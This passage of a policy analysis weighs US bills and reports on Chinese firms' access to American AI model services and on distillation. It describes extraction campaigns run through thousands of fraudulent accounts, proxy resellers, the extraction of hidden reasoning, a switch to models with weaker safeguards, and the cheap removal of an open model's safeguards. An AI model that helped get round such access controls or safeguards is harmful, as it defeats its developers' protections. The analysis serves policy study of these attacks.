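The Senate bill would also require the Commerce Department to publish a report within a year on how the law was working, after asking for public comments and meeting with industry. The bill would end BIS's authority over remote access after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

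A separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would give the government more information without adding any restriction, but a company would have nothing to report about a Chinese group's subsidiary unless it suspected misuse.

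### Bills against distillation

Other members of Congress are more worried about what customers do with a model's answers. They have introduced two bills to punish foreign companies that copy closed American models. Neither bill would require a licence for ordinary use.

Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the House on 15 April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill a week later, and Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* reports that its support was unanimous. The Senate's *BLADE Act* (Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts, 2026) followed on 5 August. Its four sponsors include Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, which has to consider the bill.

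Both bills address the "model extraction attack", which means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another AI model. The extraction must also involve at least one of three kinds of misconduct: getting round the owner's access controls, using false or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms that specifically prohibit using outputs to train another model. Officials may infer the customer's intent from evidence such as the number of requests, coordination between accounts, or activity that matches a rival model's development schedule.

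The government would have 180 days after enactment to identify who had carried out such attacks, and would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The State Department would lead this work under the House bill, and the Commerce Department under the Senate bill. Being on the list would carry no penalty in itself, but it could scare off investors and customers.

The bills differ most on the consequences for attackers. Under the House bill as introduced, a committee of officials would vote on whether to add an attacker to the Entity List, but only if the government identified the attack after its first assessment. The President could also block the attacker's property under emergency economic powers, but would not have to.

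Under the Senate bill, BIS would have to add every identified attacker to the Entity List, and the President would have to block the attacker's property. The Office of Senator Hagerty (2026) understates this in its press release, which says that the bill would "authorize" such measures. The President could avoid them only by certifying to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest and explaining why.

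Both bills extend the Entity List provisions to companies at least 50% owned by an attacker, so a Singapore subsidiary would be covered even if BIS never brought back the Affiliates Rule. They also cover "fraudulent account network providers", foreign sellers who knowingly give restricted companies access to accounts that a developer's location rules would deny them.

This last definition may not cover evasion of ownership rules. A reseller that sold a Claude account to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary would be helping it get around Anthropic's ownership rule, but the bills mention only "location restrictions". The government could argue that the ownership rule depends on where the parent is located, but adding the word "ownership" to the bills would be easier.

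### When a lawful subscription becomes a problem

Suppose Google sells Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary an account in the subsidiary's real name, and the subsidiary uses it to answer customers' questions about deliveries. Neither bill would treat this as an attack, because the subsidiary isn't training a model. Both bills also expressly exclude model training that complies with the owner's terms.

If the subsidiary's engineers save the answers and use them to improve Qwen, they break Google's rule against distillation. This would count as an attack even though the subsidiary gave its real name and paid for the service. But if Google had agreed to let the subsidiary train a small model on the answers, the same conduct would be lawful. A developer's terms of service would therefore help determine who could face government sanctions, and the developer could change those terms at any time.

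A subsidiary that lied about its owner to get a Claude account, and then used the account only for customer service, would have deceived Anthropic and broken its contract. But it would not have committed a model extraction attack, because it did not try to build or improve another model.

The definition also covers any foreign person who carries out an attack, inside or outside China, so a university laboratory in France could qualify if it trained an experimental model on a developer's outputs in breach of the developer's terms. Maldonado (2026) supports the purpose of the House bill but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research (*How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*). The committee vote and optional sanctions in the House bill give officials some room to leave such a laboratory alone. The Senate bill gives them much less, unless the President issues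 a waiver.

A subsidiary could also lose its lawful subscription because its parent company copied a model. If the government found that Alibaba's staff in Hangzhou had copied an American model, it could put the whole group on the Entity List. Listing alone would not stop Google from selling a model service to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, but blocking Alibaba's property would. Blocking is also the penalty that the government is least likely to want to use on a company as large as Alibaba.

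The government can put companies on the Entity List without either bill. As of mid-October 2026, it had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* proposed that the government also consider using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions on foreigners who steal American trade secrets. It named the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as possible targets. To use that law against a customer with an ordinary subscription, officials would have to show that the model answers the customer paid for contained a trade secret.

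| Proposal | Penalty | Effect on an open subscription that follows the seller's terms |
|---|---|---|
| House distillation bill | Public listing; possible Entity List placement and blocking of property | None, unless the government blocks the customer or its parent for an attack |
| Senate BLADE Act | Public listing; mandatory Entity List placement and blocking of property, unless waived | The same, but blocking is much more likely once officials identify an attack |
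| IAPS's proposal to use the 2022 Act | Sanctions for theft of trade secrets | None without a finding of theft |

### The House report of November 2026

Congress returned to distillation on 20 November 2026 in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP. The report is mainly about American companies that use open-weight models from China. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reviewed, the committees did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

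The committees connected this trade to distillation. They found that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models, and that Chinese developers give the resulting models away. Airbnb, for example, uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators they had paid Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

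One of the report's five groups of recommendations is headed "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". It takes up about one page out of twelve, compared with about five on sharing threat information and strengthening defences. The word "illicit" matters because the two chairmen complain in their foreword about Chinese developers that used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, which is different from a subsidiary using an account in its own name. The chairmen's main proposal is a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt, because they think businesses choose Chinese models for their price and flexibility.

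Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen also shows how penalties for distillation could affect American companies. If the President blocked Alibaba's property under the BLADE Act, Airbnb would have to determine whether running and modifying Qwen counted as dealing in that property. The exemption for information in the emergency powers law might protect Airbnb, since Alibaba published the weights for anyone to download, but the bill does not address the question. DoorDash estimated that replacing just one of its Chinese models could take six months.

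## Whether model services should be restricted

Neither distillation bill would stop OpenAI or Google from selling an ordinary subscription to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS could stop them if Congress passed the House version of the Remote Access Security Act, but officials would then have to decide whether they should. The case for a restriction depends on four claims:

1. Access to American models gives Chinese groups something that matters for US security or for the US lead in AI.
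2. Those groups cannot get the same thing elsewhere.
3. Sellers and officials can enforce a restriction.
4. The benefits are greater than the costs.

The case for restrictions fails if any of these claims is false. But each may be true of some models and customers and not of others, so it could make sense to restrict only some sales.

### What Chinese groups gain from access

A subsidiary might use an American model to run its business, to help its engineers, or to train a competing model.

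Using a model service to run a business is usually harmless. If Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary has a model answer questions about deliveries, shoppers get better answers and the company selling the service gets paid. However, a customer may pass the service on to people the seller knows nothing about. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who asked a chatbot to examine footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and judge whether one person was behaving abnormally. The user thought the chatbot was Kimi, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot, but Moonshot was secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Anthropic's Claude.

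Engineering help is a larger benefit. Anthropic found that Alibaba used Claude to build tools for developing its own models and to advance its research on model design. Zhipu used it to grade other models' answers and write training tasks, while SenseTime used it to write distillation software and monitor training runs. Nobody has published a measurement of how much time this saved. A seller would also struggle to forbid this help by contract, because a rule against training on a model's answers does not obviously cover asking the model to find a bug in the training code.

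Washington worries most about distillation, which means training a student model on another model's outputs. The most useful outputs are the original model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer, because a student model learns more from them than from the answer alone. Anthropic has Claude summarise this reasoning to make copying harder, but it says several Chinese developers found ways to get the full reasoning.

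In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers, according to Just Security. Google documented similar attempts on its Gemini models that month. Anthropic, also that month, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer.

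In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about 25,000 fake accounts it attributed to Alibaba. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that the accounts had produced nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. By September, Anthropic was attributing far more activity to Alibaba and had also named other companies. The table gives Anthropic's figures, which are for 2026 except where the period began earlier.

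| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Up to February |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Up to February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Up to February |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | April to June |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
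| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |

Alibaba's two totals cover overlapping months, so they cannot be added. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about 80 times what Anthropic reported in February. DeepSeek may have done much more distillation by then, but Anthropic may also have become better at recognising it.

China's commerce ministry said that American officials' claims of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington called a White House memo on the subject "pure slander", PC Gamer reports.

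Outsiders cannot easily check who is right, because most of the evidence is in account records that the American developers hold. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies saw the same users on their own systems. In September, the US agencies for electronic intelligence, cybersecurity and federal crime backed the general accusation in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named six companies, including five that Anthropic had also accused. The agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own records, so their advisory is not necessarily independent confirmation. Even so, the evidence is specific enough that a general denial is a weak answer to it.

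A better objection is that the accusations combine several kinds of conduct. A Chinese commentary, *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (Huxiu, 2026), separates breaking a seller's terms, opening accounts under false names, and secretly forwarding customers' data. It argues that Anthropic calls all of this a "distillation attack" so that Congress will outlaw training on a model's answers, which would otherwise be a matter for commercial dispute. Fortune (2026) also raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models.

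A Singapore subsidiary that signs up in its own name and trains a model on the service's answers has broken its contract but has not committed identity fraud.

### How much of a model's ability comes from distillation

American officials and developers say distillation has contributed heavily to the accused companies' progress, but none of them quantifies its contribution. Anthropic wrote in February that these companies' advances depended "in significant part" on American models. The three agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The third finding of the House report of November 2026 attributes much of China's apparent progress to extraction and adds that American firms also help supply the data that trains Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the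 agencies and Anthropic gave no figure.

A rough calculation shows why a number would be hard to find. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens. A developer might train a leading model on 30 trillion tokens of ordinary text, so the exchanges would add about 1%.

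That percentage probably understates their importance. A model learns language and general knowledge from the ordinary text, while developers mainly use distilled answers later, to teach it to reason, write software and carry out long tasks. Relatively few good examples can make a large difference at that stage. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected.

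The best test would be to train two models the same way, one with answers from American models and one without. Only a developer with the data could run it, and a Chinese company would have little reason to publish the result.

The delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is the closest thing to a natural experiment. If better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, as The Business Times reported, then access to other models' answers mattered to Zhipu's progress. But the report relies on one anonymous source for this, and other things may also have slowed Zhipu. The company still released GLM-5.4 that month.

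The evidence therefore better supports the claim that distillation saves Chinese developers time and money than the claim that they could not build good models on their own. The three agencies also say that distillation significantly shortens development and makes it cheaper. Saving a few months could matter a great deal in a race where the leaders are a few months apart.

It is less clear how much open sales contribute to distillation. Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic, which already refused to sell to these companies and was dealing with disguised accounts. The main evidence about openly affiliated customers is OpenAI's decision to suspend those affiliated with Alibaba, and OpenAI has not said how much they collected. The agencies do list sellers' own APIs, cloud companies and reseller networks among the routes for distillation. An account in the company's real name would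 also be more reliable than thousands of false ones that could disappear overnight.

Military use makes the argument for restriction more serious, although the public evidence is old. TechRadar reports that a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found researchers linked to the military using answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train small systems they could run themselves. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, notes that the experiments in such studies used models from 2023 and 2024, and it treats those experiments as a minimum for what Chinese researchers can do now. But anyone can now download far better models than the ones they used, so restricting today's services would not take that ability away.

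### Whether Chinese models are good enough

The most obvious objection to a restriction is that Alibaba does not need OpenAI's models, because it makes its own, called Qwen. American companies such as Airbnb choose Qwen for their own products, and if it is good enough to handle Airbnb's customers, Alibaba can use it for the same work.

American models were still ahead on average at the start of 2026. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee, which produced the November House report, think Washington can no longer count on a six-month lead in cybersecurity. The committees say an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model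 could build complete tools for attacking software about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier because it considered the model too dangerous.

The example shows how quickly a restriction on a particular model can lose its value. Customers could not buy Mythos Preview freely in April, but by September anyone could download a model with comparable skills in this area. The committees say that someone could remove the downloadable model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The example does not show that the gap has closed, because five months is close to six.

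Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that American models still do some things better than Chinese ones. Alibaba probably would not have collected 151 million exchanges if Qwen could produce the same answers. Moonshot and DeepSeek even gave some of their customers Claude's answers under their own brand names. They may have done this more to gather training data than to satisfy customers, but the data would have been worth collecting only if Claude did some things better than their own models.

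How good a substitute needs to be depends on the use. A model seven months behind is usually fine for answering routine questions, but an engineer working on a difficult program may notice the difference. For distillation, a weaker model is a poor substitute because a student model improves most when trained on the outputs of a model better than itself. The customers who can most easily find a substitute are therefore the ones whose use is least worrying.

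If Chinese models owe part of their quality to distillation, supporters of restriction can argue that Qwen is a good substitute only because Alibaba copied Claude, and that stopping the copying would make future substitutes worse. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made a similar argument in the White House memo of April 2026, writing that companies which build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models, as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This may be right about future models, but a restriction cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

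China may not need the best models to achieve its goals for AI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI, from chips to finished applications, and are not mainly trying to build artificial general intelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how China could gain an advantage by putting open models into factories, robots and logistics networks and learning from the data. An American company with a better benchmark score could not easily copy that data.

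The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that officials should look at what Chinese systems can do, not just how far behind they are. It judges that systems from seven leading developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, could already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks. This is a reason to take the danger seriously, but also to doubt that cutting off model services would remove it.

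A restriction makes sense only for models that are clearly better than anything a customer can download. BIS applied the same idea in its abandoned control on model weights, which exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. Officials would have to keep testing both American and Chinese models, because the models worth restricting would change with almost every major release.

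### What sellers can see and stop

A seller can easily refuse a customer that uses its own name, because it can close the account at any time. Heim (then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation) and Egan similarly argued in a December 2023 comment to BIS that governments can control access to cloud computing more precisely than shipped chips.

A chip seller has little control after the first sale, because the buyer may pass the chips on or use them for something else. A cloud company can keep checking who its customers are, see how much computing they use, and restrict their accounts if circumstances change. Heim and Egan therefore opposed a ban on a whole country. They wanted cloud companies to identify their largest customers, refuse large amounts of computing to firms on the Entity List, and watch for trends among smaller users. If a serious risk appeared,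 the government could widen the restriction quickly.

Much of this applies to model services too. The seller often sees even more than a cloud company does, because it can read the questions and answers. But the argument for waiting is weaker. After OpenAI closes an account used for distillation, the customer can still train on every answer it has saved, whereas a customer cut off by a cloud company loses the machines.

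The amount of computing is also a weaker indicator of danger. A shopping company might send a million harmless questions a day, while a developer could learn something valuable from a few thousand well-chosen ones. Heim and Egan recognised that customers could spread their work over several cloud companies to stay below a limit. This is even easier with questions to a model, because each question is separate.

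Customers who hide their identity are harder to stop. Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Most of the 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's network appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so a rule against customers in China would not have caught them.

Those accounts may not have looked busy. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through this network. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, about what an office worker might send. Alibaba's traffic stood out more. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, though a legitimate business using automated software could send as many.

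Sellers look for patterns across accounts. Thousands of supposedly unrelated customers may pay in the same way, send requests at coordinated times, or repeatedly target the same narrow skill. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. After Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic can also require suspicious users to prove their identity.

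Developers can also conceal their ownership of the company that buys access. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a company that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and did not disclose its parent. An ownership rule would cover this company, but the seller would first have to discover the connection. A developer may not even need an account. Anthropic says SenseTime bought saved conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it could distil the model without sending it those requests. A licence requirement for model services would do little to prevent this unless it also covered the resale of answers.

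A restriction can still be useful despite these failures. Smugglers get around chip controls too, but the controls still raise their costs. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable 5 but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. But it then turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model, because its staff thought the safeguards there were weaker. According to TechRadar, the Trump administration has also claimed that Moonshot distilled Fable for its Kimi K3 model.

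Zhipu's switch is one of the better arguments for a government rule rather than separate company policies. If only one seller is strict, a customer can go to another. A rule for every American seller would remove some of those alternatives, including Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models. But it would not make disguised customers easier to find, and they would still look for the seller with the weakest checks.

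The threat of punishment might deter some companies. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan in the White House memo would scare Chinese developers. The plan was mainly to share intelligence with American companies and help them build defences, which is milder than the sanctions Congress is considering. The Huxiu commentator says ByteDance chose to forbid distillation because it had learned from TikTok how a commercial dispute can become a national security case. Companies with large foreign businesses have more to lose from such a case than those that earn most of their money in China.

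A restriction would probably work well against open sales, slow disguised access somewhat, and do nothing about answers already in circulation. It would therefore mainly affect customers who have been honest about who they are.

### What a restriction would cost

The most direct cost of a restriction would be lost revenue, though the amount at stake in the Singapore sales is unknown. ByteDance's spending at Microsoft shows how large a single customer can be, although China brought in only a small share of Microsoft's revenue in 2024. Some of the lost spending would go to Chinese model developers, which could use it to improve their products.

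Each company has a commercial interest in its own position. OpenAI argues that nationality alone should not decide access and that it can watch for misuse, which lets it retain paying customers. Google can say that it offers a product in a lawful market under clear terms, which also brings business to its cloud. Microsoft presents itself as a link between the American and Chinese AI industries and earns money from both. Anthropic argues that Beijing can force a parent company to hand over what its subsidiary obtains. But Anthropic has already given up these customers, so a general ban would cost its competitors more, and Anthropic would gain if fewer companies sold cheap copies of Claude's abilities.

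An argument that serves a company's commercial interest can still be right, but that interest is a reason to want outside evidence, such as a count of OpenAI's distillation cases or an independent check of Anthropic's attributions.

In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) warned that some measures against distillation could backfire by making American companies less competitive or drawing resources away from other threats. She preferred measures such as sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse, which would also help with other problems. Makers of business software would have the same worry about a broad licence requirement, since they would have to investigate the owners of foreign customers who pose no risk.

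American companies would also no longer see what some customers are doing. Anthropic's reports are good evidence for this, even though the company favours strict rules. In traffic that DeepSeek had forwarded, it saw engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force and an IT worker exposing passwords to a Russian government database. Anthropic writes that providers gain a view of real-world threats "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack".

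On the other hand, Anthropic obtained this information while refusing to sell to Chinese companies, so a ban would not cut off all such information. A customer that knows an American company can read its questions is also likely to keep its most sensitive work elsewhere. Sellers would lose mostly their view of ordinary commercial uses, along with the named contact and billing record that make changes in behaviour easier to notice.

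A restriction could also push Chinese companies to rely on their own models sooner. Heim and Egan gave this as a reason not to ban cloud access, and many people have made the same argument about chips. The argument is less persuasive for models, because China already has several strong developers and has made open models a national strategy. Alibaba, for example, would keep improving Qwen whether or not it could buy from OpenAI.

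The House Select Committee on the CCP argued in its April 2026 investigation that China's weakness in making chips leaves it with lagging models and a need for foreign computing power, and that the United States has not fully exploited this dependence. The argument is strong for chips, which China cannot yet make in the quality and numbers it wants, but dependence on model services is much weaker. The government can also use that leverage only once, because a company that loses access will rebuild its products around another model and may not return.

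Beijing would probably treat a restriction as another step in a longer campaign of technology controls. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai describes the distillation accusations as a new round of such controls, driven by American unease about China's open models. China could respond with its own controls, such as the ones it imposed on 16 American entities and has suspended during the trade talks. It has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, which would hurt American companies that have built products on them.

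Singapore would also bear some of the burden of a rule based on the headquarters test, which would cut off companies that are legally Singaporean, employ local staff and may have done nothing wrong. Singapore's government has offered to help with checks on chips, whose misuse could damage the country's reputation as a trading centre, but it might be less willing to help investigate who is using a chatbot.

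Restrictions would also make other partners warier of relying on American services. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, customers in allied countries lost access along with everyone else. The US government cannot switch off a copy of Qwen that a company has already downloaded. The more often it interrupts model services, the more attractive a downloaded model becomes to a bank in Jakarta or a hospital in São Paulo, even if the American model is better.

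### Broad and narrow restrictions

These costs depend heavily on what the government restricts. The broadest option, a ban on all model services for every company with a Chinese parent, would stop many harmless uses that Chinese models can serve almost as well, and it would annoy Singapore for little gain. The evidence about distillation does not justify such a ban, since most of the companies it would cover have never been accused of distillation.

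A narrower rule could apply only to models well ahead of the best open ones, and only to groups that develop competing models or against which officials have good evidence of distillation. It could require a licence for large-scale use and for fine-tuning, but exempt small accounts. This would resemble what Heim and Egan proposed for computing power, but Alibaba is not on the Entity List, so officials would need another way to identify it.

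The case for a narrow rule is reasonable. Competitors that want to learn from a better model gain the most from access to it and have the fewest substitutes, and there are few enough of them for every seller to know their names. The cost to American companies would also be limited, because most of their foreign customers would notice no change.

Its weakness is that the same groups are the best at getting access in other ways. If Alibaba can run thousands of false accounts at Anthropic, it could try the same at OpenAI as soon as its real account closes. OpenAI would then lose an account it could monitor and might not detect the false ones. How much this matters depends on how much Alibaba's users took through their open accounts before June 2026, and how quickly OpenAI noticed. OpenAI has those records and says it reported the matter to the government, so officials are in a much better position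 to judge than the public is.
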